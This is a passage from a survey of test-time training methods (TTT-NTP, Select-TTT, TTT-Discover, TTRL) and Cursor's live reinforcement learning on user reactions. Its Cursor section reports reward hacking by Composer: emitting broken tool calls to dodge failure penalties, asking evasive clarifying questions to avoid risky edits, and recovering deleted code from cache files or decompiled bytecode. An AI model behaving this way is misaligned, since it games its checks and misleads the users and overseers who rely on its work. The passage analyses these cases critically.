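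Feng and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-4B on about 35 billion more tokens, with and without the fast weights. They tested both versions on RULER, a set of synthetic tasks that require a model to find and use information in long texts. The fast weights raised the score from 74.3 to 78.7 at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000, but lowered it slightly at 4,000.

Later tests were less favourable. Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, argued that the target was at fault. Their method, TTT-NTP, keeps W_down as the fast weights but uses as its target the vector that the same layer computes for the next token. This ties the update more closely to the prediction task that the model originally learned. They compared four versions of each of four models on RULER, averaging over lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

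| Model | As released | Further training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

TTT-NTP improved every model by between 2.9 and 4.1 points, while In-Place TTT left all four below their released versions. Much of that drop came from the further training, which by itself lowered the scores of three of the four models by at least 4 points. The In-Place version of Qwen3-4B was also adapted on only 2 billion tokens, far fewer than Feng and colleagues used. The comparison shows that In-Place TTT is sensitive to its training recipe, and it doesn't refute the original result.

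At the moment of use, TTT-NTP makes one large change where In-Place TTT makes many small ones. The model reads the whole prompt and then solves for the change to W_down, ΔW, that minimises

‖Y − (W_down + ΔW)X‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

X contains the keys from the prompt, or from its last 8,192 tokens if the prompt is longer than that, and Y contains the targets. The second term penalises large changes, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model adds a scaled version of ΔW to its weights, generates the answer and then restores the original matrix.

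Performance depends heavily on the exact form of this step. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced it with the simpler sum of products that the method uses during training, applied to the whole prompt at once, Llama's average was 12.6, compared with 55.8 for the model as released. Keys that occurred often in the prompt dominated the update. A rule that is safe in many small steps, in a network trained with them, can therefore badly damage the same network when applied in a single step. Resetting the weights afterwards would keep the damage from affecting the next prompt, but the answer to the current one would already be wrong.

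General knowledge and common-sense scores changed little after TTT-NTP training, with the largest average drop just under one point. Those benchmarks consist mostly of short questions, so they provide little evidence of how an update from a long document affects a model's other abilities while the update is in place. Ouyang and colleagues call for tests of factuality and robustness before the method is used where errors would have serious consequences.

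### Choosing what to write

In-Place TTT gives every chunk of text the same influence over the weights. In *Select-TTT*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026) suspected that this was why it barely improved answers to realistic questions. They tested it on LongMemEval-S, a set of 500 questions about long histories of conversations between a user and an assistant, where it raised a Llama model's accuracy only from 33.4 to 33.6 per cent. The benchmark labels the conversations that contain each answer, so they could adjust the updates from those chunks separately from the rest. Strengthening the updates from chunks with the answer raised accuracy to 37.8 per cent, while strengthening the others lowered it to 29.6 per cent.

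A working system doesn't have those labels, so Select-TTT estimates each chunk's relevance. It applies the model's own output stage to every position in the chunk and measures how much probability this gives to the words of the user's question. It then turns the scores of the top tenth of positions into a multiplier for that chunk's update. The multipliers average about 1 and are capped at 10. With this change Llama reached 37.4 per cent. For Qwen3-4B, uniform updates had lowered accuracy from 27.2 to 25.4 per cent, and selective ones raised it to 28.8.

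The gains are modest and the relevance estimate is rough. With chunks of 2,048 tokens, the top-ranked chunk contained the answer only 20 per cent of the time, but this was about twice as often as with two standard ways of ranking text. When Wu and colleagues removed both the smooth weighting across chunks and the cap on the multiplier, Llama's accuracy dropped to 23.0 per cent, well below the unmodified model's.

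Select-TTT also gives the user some influence over what the model learns from a text, because a different question about the same history produces different weights. But nobody approves the individual updates. On the outside-decision reading, the argument for allowing them would have to be that people chose the rule in advance and that its effects end once the model has answered.

### Parts that change at different speeds

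All these methods divide a model into weights that change during an input and weights that don't. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one of many possible divisions. It describes any model as a set of learning processes, each with its own data and update frequency. An ordinary Transformer uses only the two extremes of frequency, because its attention responds to every token while its MLPs never change after training. The paper compares the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new lasting ones.

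Their own design, Hope, fills in the middle of the scale by replacing the single MLP with a chain of memory parts that update at different rates. Parts that update more often adapt faster but hold information for less time. Hope also has a component that learns its own update algorithm. In a test-time training layer, people write the update rule and training tunes it, whereas in Hope, training produces more of the rule itself. This makes Hope the hardest design in this section to fit under the fixed-algorithm reading.

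Whether a change outlasts the input depends on what the operator restores when the input ends, not on how often the changed part updates. If the operator restores every part of Hope, even the slowest change is temporary, like the changes in a model with fast weights. A reliable reset has to cover every part, because information from the input can remain in the slow parts if the operator restores only the fast ones. That information may also return to the fast parts, because Behrouz and colleagues designed the parts to exchange knowledge so that the model can partly recover what one of them has forgotten.

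Behrouz and colleagues favour systems that have no separate training and testing phases and manage their memory continually. Such systems would have little use for a full reset. Tandon and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a robot controller trained itself on its video feed as it worked, and it improved much more when the researchers never reset it. What it had just learned was still useful for what came next, as is often the case in a long job for one user. But without resets, what a model computes no longer depends only on its released weights and the current input. Two copies of the same model that had worked for different people would have different weights, so a test of one would be weaker evidence about the other.

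## Fine-tuning on a single task and then restoring the weights

A model can learn more from a task than fast weights allow and still return to its original weights. The usual way is to train an adapter on the task with ordinary gradient steps, use the adapted model for the task, and then remove the adapter. This can work even if the developer never prepared the model for updates. The hard part is finding something to train on, since nobody has the answer to the task yet. Some methods use examples that came with the task or that the model makes up. Others let the model attempt the task thousands of times and reward the better attempts.

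### Learning a puzzle from its own examples

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) trained language models on visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. Language models of the time did badly at finding the rule from examples in the prompt with their weights unchanged. GPT-4o solved 9 per cent of the puzzles this way.

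A handful of pairs is very little to train on, so Akyürek and colleagues turned each puzzle into many. They held out one pair at a time as the question, so a puzzle with four pairs gives four practice puzzles, each with three examples and a known answer. They also shuffled the order of the examples, flipped and rotated the grids, and swapped the colours. Flipping every grid in a puzzle still leaves a consistent rule to find, so each copy is a valid exercise. They used at most 250 exercises per puzzle and trained a separate adapter on each set.

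The adapted model answered several flipped or rotated versions of the real question. The program then reversed the transformations and selected final answers by a two-stage vote. It kept the three most common answers within each type of transformation, then chose the two most common overall, because ARC allows two attempts.

On a sample of 80 puzzles, training raised the share that a model of 1 billion weights solved from 5 to 29 per cent. Akyürek and colleagues then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Without the flipped, rotated and recoloured copies, the model solved 55 per cent fewer puzzles. When it trained on single pairs, without other examples alongside, it solved 38 per cent fewer. With one adapter shared across all the puzzles, it solved 24 per cent fewer, probably because puzzles that look alike but follow different rules pulled the weights in conflicting directions.

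On the full public set, training and voting together raised the score of a model with 8 billion weights from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent. Combining the method with another team's model and a system that solves puzzles by writing programs raised the score to 61.9 per cent, about the same as the average person's. On puzzles that ARC's organisers kept hidden, the combined system scored 47.5 per cent. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the hidden puzzles were less like the training material, and they acknowledge that tuning the method on 80 of the public puzzles may have inflated the public score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) has since reported a score of 97.5 per cent for that general-purpose model on this first version of ARC.

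Separate adapters worked better than a shared one, which suits a task-limited design because isolating the tasks did not reduce accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of mostly verbal reasoning tasks, a shared adapter did better. Separate adapters still improved on putting ten examples in the prompt, raising average accuracy from 50.5 to 57.8 per cent. But on one of the 27 tasks, evaluating true-or-false expressions, accuracy fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent. Training on a task's own examples can therefore make a model worse at that task, and an operator without other questions to test it on would not notice.

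### Agents that train when they are unsure

Most requests to an AI agent, a system that acts by calling software tools, arrive without worked examples. Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time*, had the model write its own. Their method, TT-SI, handles each request as follows:

1. It compares the probabilities that the model gives to the available tools. If the favourite leads the runner-up by at least 0.95, the model answers straight away.
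2. If the lead is smaller, the model writes one similar request and an answer to it.
3. The program trains an adapter on this single example, going over it five times.
4. The adapted model answers the real request.
5. The program restores the original weights before the next request.

The threshold is strict enough that a model stops to train even when it gives one tool a probability of 0.90 and the next 0.08, a lead of 0.82. On SealTool, a test of 294 requests, the rule caught 96 per cent of the model's mistakes but also flagged 53 per cent of the requests the model would have got right.

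TT-SI raised the average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion weights from 54.7 to 60.1 per cent across four tests of tool use. It is surprising that training on one example the model generates itself helps at all, particularly without the correct answer. Acikgoz and colleagues think the training brings out knowledge the model already has but does not reliably use. They accept that it cannot supply missing knowledge, such as a newly introduced medical concept.

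The paper's figures suggest that much of TT-SI's gain comes from making the model more consistent. When the original model answered each request five times and the program took the most common answer, accuracy rose to 58.1 per cent without any training. At least one of the five answers was correct for 65.9 per cent of requests, so the untrained model could already find a right answer to more requests than the trained model got right on a single try. This matters for the capability-ceiling reading because an update that makes a model more dependable at things it can already do adds less power than one that teaches it something new. TT-SI does a little more than improve consistency, though, because the share of requests with at least one correct answer in five also rose, to 69.3 per cent.

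An uncertain request took about 7.3 seconds, compared with 1.8 for a confident one. These times exclude loading, merging and saving files, which Acikgoz and colleagues say accounted for most of the extra delay. At the usual threshold, the program trained 190 adapters for SealTool's 294 requests and scored 72.4 per cent. Training on every request raised the score to 73.5 per cent. A version that put the self-generated example in the prompt instead of training on it scored 68.4 per cent, about 2 points above the untrained model. An operator could therefore have had about a third of the improvement without changing the weights.

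People set the threshold and wrote the procedure, but the model's own uncertainty triggers each update, and the model trains on text it wrote itself. On the outside-decision reading, people therefore control the rule but not what the model learns from it. When Acikgoz and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, write the examples instead, average accuracy rose by only another 0.9 points. This suggests that another system can supply the training data without lowering accuracy, and an operator could choose one whose output people had examined.

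### Reinforcement learning on one problem

Neither method helps with a problem that no one has solved, because the model cannot write a trustworthy example of a solution. It can still learn from its own attempts if a program can score them. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, a reward function scores each one, and a gradient step makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers normally do this over thousands of problems to improve the model in general. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which does it on a single problem with the aim of finding one solution better than any known.

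That aim changes what the training should reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average score, which suits a model that will serve many users, but a model searching for a record can fail almost every time as long as it succeeds once. The ordinary reward also rises only slightly for a breakthrough. If the best known program runs in 2,000 microseconds and the reward is one divided by the running time, a program that takes 1,900 gets a reward only about 5 per cent higher, even if finding it required a new idea.

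TTT-Discover therefore maximises a different quantity:

log of the average of e^(βR)

The gradient step weights each attempt by e^(βR) divided by the average of e^(βR) across attempts, minus 1, where R is the attempt's reward and β sets how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose three attempts score 0, 1 and 2. Ordinary reinforcement learning subtracts the average score from each, which gives weights of −1, 0 and 1. With β at 2, the new weights are about −0.95, −0.65 and 1.60, so training now discourages the middle attempt, which ordinary reinforcement learning would leave alone. A large β makes training unstable at the start, while a small one leaves too little signal near the end, so the program adjusts β during training. A separate penalty discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour.

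The program also saves earlier solutions and lets the model build on them. It picks starting points with the highest value of

Q + cP √(1 + T) / (1 + n)

Q is the best reward any attempt starting from that solution has reached, and P is larger for solutions that rank higher. n is the number of times the program has built on the solution, and T is the total number of such attempts across all solutions. The constant c sets how much the program explores. The second term shrinks as n grows, so the program gradually turns to solutions it has built on less often.

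Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and trained only an adapter. Each run had 50 training steps with 512 attempts per step, 25,600 in all, and cost about $500. A run continues through all 50 steps even if the model beats the record earlier, then returns the best solution found.

They report results for every problem they tried. For the main problems, the table compares their results with the best human result, the best earlier AI result, and the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model with its weights frozen.

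| Problem | Best human | Earlier AI | Frozen model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Graphics-chip program, microseconds on an H100 (lower) | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
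| Programming contest, geometry (higher) | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling (higher) | 847,674,723 | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from cell data (higher) | 0.64 | – | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The method fell short on the second inequality. It also failed to beat the best human entry in another chip-programming contest, and only matched the known records for packing circles into a square. Some of the wins were narrow. In the geometry contest, its program was scored retrospectively and beat the top human score of more than half a million by 65 points. On the cell data, a search that rewrote its prompts repeatedly without changing the weights scored 0.70, almost as high as the trained model.

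How trustworthy these results are depends on what the reward measured. The mathematical results are the safest. The model's output is a step function, and Davide Torlo, a mathematician who reviewed the work, notes that anyone can confirm the new bound by evaluating the function at a finite set of points, without having to trust the model. Training also improved what the reward measured in the chip contest and in the noise-removal task, but both results left a further question for people to check. The contest's organisers praised the winning program but warned that its low-precision arithmetic could cause numerical trouble in full workloads. Eric Sun, the biologist who reviewed the noise-removal method, warned that a better score may not bring better biological insight.

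Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tested how much the weight updates contributed. On the chip program, the full method's best result ran in 1,203 microseconds by their own timing. The best program took 2,061 microseconds with saved solutions but no training, and 5,274 with training but no saved solutions, which was barely faster than the frozen model's 5,352 with neither. Training with the ordinary average-score objective instead of the special one gave 1,986. On this problem, the weight updates helped a lot, but only when combined with the special objective and saved solutions. Each figure is for the best program from a run, and the researchers say more tuning might have improved the weaker versions.

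Later work tries to get similar results while changing less. *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (2026) proposes a fixed model with an external memory of scored attempts, because training large models during the search is slow and expensive. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a compromise in which a small model with 8 billion weights learns to suggest strategies and a frozen gpt-oss-120b carries them out. On a problem called Polyomino, this method scored 83.19 and cost about $120, while TTT-Discover scored 83.72 and cost $283. The large model that writes the solutions stays as its developer released it, but the small model that guides it still changes.

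TTT-Discover fits the outside-decision reading well, because a person picks the problem, writes the reward function and sets the budget. It fits less well under a capability ceiling, because the goal "beat every known solution" does not specify how much ability is enough, and the objective still rewards improvement after the model has broken the record. A bounded order needs a preference that levels off with effort, but here the only bound is the 50-step limit.

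### When the model's majority is the reward

TTT-Discover needs a program that can score solutions. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement with test-time reinforcement learning, which samples 64 answers to a question and treats the most common one as correct. It then trains the model on 32 of them, with a reward of 1 for each that matches that answer and 0 for the rest. The model trains on a whole set of test questions, not a single problem, and never sees an answer key.

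Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1 to 54.9, although it lost 1.4 points on one of them, a set of graduate-level science questions. Some of the gain may reflect better answering habits more than better mathematics. On the easiest questions in one benchmark, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 25.9 to 71.2 per cent while its average answer shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest questions, its accuracy rose by 16.8 points.

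Zuo and colleagues explain why voting works even when the vote is often wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the majority answer was correct for only 37 per cent of questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. Suppose that 10 of 64 answers agree on a wrong number, 3 are right, and the other 51 are wrong in various ways. The vote picks the wrong number, but the other 51 wrong answers still correctly receive a reward of 0, so about 80 per cent of the rewards are correct.

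This defence leaves out the direction of the training. In the same example, all ten rewards of 1 go to the wrong answer. A gradient step can therefore make the model worse on that question even when a high proportion of the rewards are correct.

The error can then reinforce itself. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, the right one 30 per cent, and other answers 30 per cent. The wrong answer wins the vote and earns the reward. If each round of training multiplies its odds by 1.5, its share rises from 40 to 50 per cent, then to 60 and 69. The right answer's share falls from 30 to 25, then to 20 and about 15. The model looks more certain after each round, while its chance of recovering declines. Once all the sampled answers agree, they earn the same reward, so the scores no longer distinguish better answers from worse ones.

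The same arithmetic helps the model when the majority is right, which helps explain how training can succeed overall. Because TTRL takes a new vote each time, progress on some questions can also correct the vote on others. On AMC, another set of competition problems, a small model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its majority-vote accuracy before training. That would be impossible if the model only learned to repeat the original majority answers.

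Drawing more samples prevents only some wrong majority votes. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two causes of a wrong vote. More samples help when the model favours the right answer overall but happens to produce a misleading sample, but they make a wrong vote more likely when the model's most likely answer is itself wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that majority voting discards every minority answer, however good its reasoning, which is a problem on hard questions where the right answer is often in the minority.

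Several proposed remedies make the reward harder to earn. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only if agreement is strong, and uses weaker votes to rule answers out. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with a tool, which adds evidence from outside the model, so a popular but false answer can lose. The tool check addresses the cause more directly, since a model with a firm misconception can give the same wrong answer in most of its samples. It also makes TTRL more like TTT-Discover and gives it a signal that Chen and colleagues rank higher.

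Even when training raises accuracy, it may narrow the range of solutions the model can find. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), a modified version of TTRL raised the share of correct single answers from 0.354 to 0.481. But when a separate scoring model picked the best of 32 answers, accuracy fell from 0.603 to 0.526 after training. With a bonus for exploration, it fell only to 0.569, but single answers hardly improved. *MS-TTRL* (2026) found a similar pattern on problems with several valid solutions. Accuracy rose substantially, but the share of valid solutions the model could find declined late in training.

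An outside check does not prevent this narrowing. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) argues that it happens because training one model on one score discourages risky attempts. Its method trains several adapters together and encourages exploration where their predictions differ. This improved the best score on three of four discovery problems and matched it on the fourth.

### Ability outside the task

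The available measurements suggest that training a model on one task also makes it better at others, which gives an operator more reason to worry about what the adapted model might do than if the gains were confined to that task. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and tested it on the others. It improved substantially on all of them, which they took as evidence that the model had not just memorised answers to the questions it practised. This is useful to a developer who wants a general model, but under a capability ceiling it means the model gains abilities that its task does not require.

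Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite earlier work in which reinforcement learning on a single problem from a mathematics dataset improved a model on other problems in the same dataset. Akyürek and colleagues saw a similar effect with their shared adapter on BIG-Bench Hard, where training on logic puzzles with five objects also helped with three-object puzzles and didn't hurt word sorting.

All of these gains are between related tasks, mostly in mathematics and formal reasoning. An operator can't infer from them whether 50 training steps on chip programs have also made a model better at, say, finding security flaws in software. Yudkowsky's point about cars and planes gives a reason to check. TTT-Discover's penalty for drifting from the original model limits such side effects but doesn't rule them out, because a small average change in behaviour can include a large change in some cases. The operator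 would also have to check before removing the adapter, because removing it also removes any side effects.

Fine-tuning a model on a single task can make it forget other things it learned. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that their model need not perform robustly, because it won't be deployed later. Whatever it forgets doesn't make a record-breaking function any worse. But it would matter if the model forgot when to refuse a request or ask for help, and self-training can have effects of that kind.

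### What a reset restores

Acikgoz and colleagues' program restores the original weights after every uncertain request, so errors and forgetting cannot build up across requests. TTT-Discover's published algorithm does not include a restoration step. It ends by returning a solution, and an operator who wants the original model back has to remove the adapter. The operator loses nothing by removing it, because the solution works without the adapted model.

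Restoring the weights does not undo the adapted model's actions. In one of the test requests used by Acikgoz and colleagues, the agent has to move a doctor's appointment to a different day and doctor. In real use, a wrong call would leave the patient with the wrong appointment long after the weights were restored.

Saved files can also preserve what the model learned. Acikgoz and colleagues' program saves files after training, so an adapter can remain on disk after the model in memory returns to its original state. TTT-Discover keeps its attempts and their scores in a buffer. An operator who saved that buffer could start the next run from its best solutions, or train the original weights on the same attempts and probably recover much of what the reset removed. Passing solutions from one system to another is already normal practice. For the geometry contest, Yuksekgonul and colleagues started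 from another AI system's program, which would have placed fifth, and improved it to first.

Chen and colleagues observe that weight updates made during use last for a session, whereas changes to an agent's prompts, tools and memory can accumulate indefinitely. An agent that reset its weights after every job could therefore still use the calculator loophole by starting each job with the best results of previous jobs, which its weight updates helped to produce.

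The reset also happens only after the task, so the adapted model chooses the tool or writes the program that a computer then runs, even though the developer tested the original model. With TT-SI, the difference between the two comes from one example and lasts a few seconds. In a TTT-Discover run, it grows over 50 steps, and on the mathematical problems the system runs code from the changing model at every step, for up to ten minutes per attempt.

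Testers could deal with this by evaluating the whole procedure instead of the original weights. The accuracy figures for TT-SI already include its updates, as they do for fast weights that reset for each input. A safety evaluation could include them too, but each uncertain request would take roughly four times as long to run. Evaluating TTT-Discover this way would be far more expensive, at about $50,000 in total for a fresh run on each of 100 test problems. Testers could instead save a few checkpoints during one run and examine those, but the results would apply only to that problem and those steps, and the next problem would produce a different model.

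## A coding product retrained on its users every few hours

An operator can undo the updates described in the last two sections by restoring the original weights. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained two of its models in a way that keeps every change, because each version starts from the previous one. The company releases a version to its customers, records how they react, trains the model on those reactions and releases the result.

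The two models are Tab, which suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole programming tasks. Almost all public information about this training comes from Cursor's blog posts and a technical report. The company measured the results itself, on its own users, and the posts give percentages without the underlying data.

### Tab and the value of showing nothing

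Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports more than 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes Tab can't make a good one because the programmer's intent can't be inferred from the code.

One way to avoid showing unwanted suggestions is to filter them out. GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, did this in 2022, according to an outside analysis that Jackson and colleagues cite. A small separate model computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. Cursor instead wanted Tab itself to stop producing suggestions that people would reject.

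For that, the reward has to make silence worth choosing. Jackson and colleagues illustrate it with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

At p = 0.4, showing the suggestion earns an average reward of 0.15, which is better than silence. At p = 0.1, it loses 0.15 on average. A model that maximises this reward therefore makes a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. Rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 would move the threshold to 50 per cent. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated because it also depends on a suggestion's size and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

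Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient method, a form of reinforcement learning, without giving it p, the probability that a programmer accepts a suggestion. If Tab shows a given suggestion with probability s, its expected reward is s(p − 0.25), and the gradient with respect to s is p − 0.25. Training therefore raises s where programmers accept more than a quarter of the suggestions and lowers it where they accept fewer.

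This works only with fresh data, because each update changes the model's behaviour, and users' reactions to its old suggestions no longer show how they would react to its current ones. Researchers call data from the current model on-policy, and Cursor can get more of it only by releasing the updated model and observing what users do. At the time of the post, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

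The resulting model makes 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accept them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. On these figures, Tab mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which makes it more pleasant to use but not much more powerful.

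### Composer's five-hour loop

Cursor's Composer reads and edits files, runs commands and searches the web. Developers usually train such agents in simulation. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained the version released in March 2026 this way, applying reinforcement learning to all the model's weights in imitations of Cursor sessions. During this training, the weights can change partway through an attempt. Cursor reports that, unlike some of the voting methods in the last section, the training did not narrow the model's range, since the best result from several attempts improved along with the average.

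Simulating a computer is fairly easy, but simulating the person who gives it instructions is much harder. In simulation, for instance, Cursor's engineers have to write down how much a programmer minds waiting. They used this penalty:

penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt uses, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k at 1 and q at 0.5, the first 3 units of x subtract 2 points and the next 5 subtract another 2. The formula is based on the belief that people notice extra effort more on an easy job than on a long one, and the reactions of real users could show whether that is true.

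Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026 how Cursor trains on those users directly:

1. Software in the editor records how people respond to the current version. Cursor gathers billions of tokens of these interactions.
2. Its systems convert the responses into rewards.
3. Training calculates a change to all the model's weights and applies it.
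4. The updated model goes through a set of tests, which look for significant declines.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five releases a day. Users receive them through Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. Because the update changes every weight instead of adding a removable adapter, undoing it requires a saved checkpoint. Jackson and colleagues say the reward is noisy, so each step needs a large batch of data. Pooling data from so many users limits how much one malicious person can influence the model, but it also makes a fault that harms only a few people hard to detect.

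Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, giving different users different versions and comparing the results.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edits that stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
| Users who send a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

The changes are all in the direction Cursor wanted, but they are small apart from the shorter waits. Jackson and colleagues don't report margins of error, the number of users or the length of the test. The first two measures are also close to what the training rewards, since both record how users respond to the model's work. Bug reports from a month later would be better evidence that the code had improved.

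The tests before each release include CursorBench, which Cursor builds from its own engineers' sessions. The requests are short, with a median of 390 characters, and the solutions change a median of 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks. CursorBench also grades code quality and how the agent interacts with the user. It is probably a better guide to real use than the public tests. However, a check for significant declines will miss small ones, which can add up over many releases.

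Test material can also leak into the training data. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report*, using private sessions avoids this problem completely. But Cursor later trained a model with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, and disclosed in *Introducing Grok 4.5* that the training data had accidentally included an old snapshot of Cursor's codebase. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, so Cursor left out the score.

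### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

In reward hacking, a model earns a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Jackson and colleagues think the risk is greater in live training, because every step from recording a click to calculating the reward may contain a flaw that the model can learn to exploit. They describe two cases.

One problem involved tool calls, the formatted commands that Composer writes to read a file or run a program. Cursor's training originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor calls this deliberate, but the math of training can explain it without any intention. A discarded example doesn't change the weights, while a failed attempt with valid calls changes them to make those calls less likely. Because the probabilities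 of all possible outputs add up to 1, other outputs then become more likely. These include broken calls, which nothing in the training made less likely again. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. It doesn't explain in its post how the problem was found.

Other developers have made the opposite mistake. In the paper *Arctic-SWE*, researchers at the data company Snowflake passed 13 deliberately malformed tool calls through four public systems for training agents. The software repaired and ran most of the calls, which could then be rewarded if the attempt succeeded. In Snowflake's own training, a model's performance collapsed after a long run as formatting problems appeared. Performance no longer collapsed when the researchers checked the model's raw output instead of the repaired version.

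Composer also exploited its reward in a way that was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower the reward, while code it never wrote could not. It began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, so a person reading one conversation might have seen nothing wrong. Across all conversations, however, the share of responses with edits kept falling, and nothing in the reward stopped the decline. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

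Tab's reward also makes making no suggestion safer than making one that is likely to fail, and in Tab this had the intended effect. A programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing, whereas an unnecessary question from Composer delays an edit the programmer has asked for.

The correction also carries a risk for task-limited AI. Arbital's article lists the ability to ask users before acting as one of a genie's advantages. If the new reward punished questions too heavily, it would train the model not to ask, even while the rate of edits looked good. Jackson and colleagues say they want Composer to ask when a prompt is unclear and to avoid over-eager editing, but they don't say how the reward distinguishes useful questions from evasive ones.

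### Whether real users keep the model honest

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark exposes it. Real users are less forgiving because they are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

Cursor's own examples give this only limited support. Users received the broken calls and the unnecessary questions, and some were presumably annoyed. But the training discarded the examples with broken calls and didn't penalize the model for the questions. Users can correct a model only through reactions that the reward includes. In the one case where Cursor explains how it discovered the problem, it did so through monitoring, and it doesn't mention complaints.

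Monitoring also catches unwanted behavior in simulated training. While training Composer 2 on simulated tasks, engineers noticed that it had begun leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments or doing everything through the terminal, so they added rewards to correct these habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes more inventive cheating by the next version. Some of its training tasks removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case, the model used a leftover cache file to recover the signature of a deleted function, which specifies the function's inputs and outputs. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the form in which Java programs run, to reconstruct another company's programming interface. Cursor found these workarounds with monitoring tools that use AI agents.

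The argument does hold for some kinds of cheating. A customer who asks for a new feature has no deleted copy of it for the model to find, so live training is unlikely to teach the model to look for one. And a program that only appears to work will often fail when the customer uses it.

Users are much worse at catching faults that don't stop a program from working. In March 2026, Composer typically received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If somebody discovers three months later that the edit opened a security hole, the model has already received its reward for code that the user kept. It gets the same reward when a busy programmer accepts code without reading it. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, because users will then judge a complete result. That should expose more failures, though still not those that a working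 program conceals.

Cursor also points out that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. This is correct, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. Supporting Cursor's claim would require comparing how long similar faults survive in live and simulated training, and its posts on Composer don't include that comparison.

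### Whether the loop still runs

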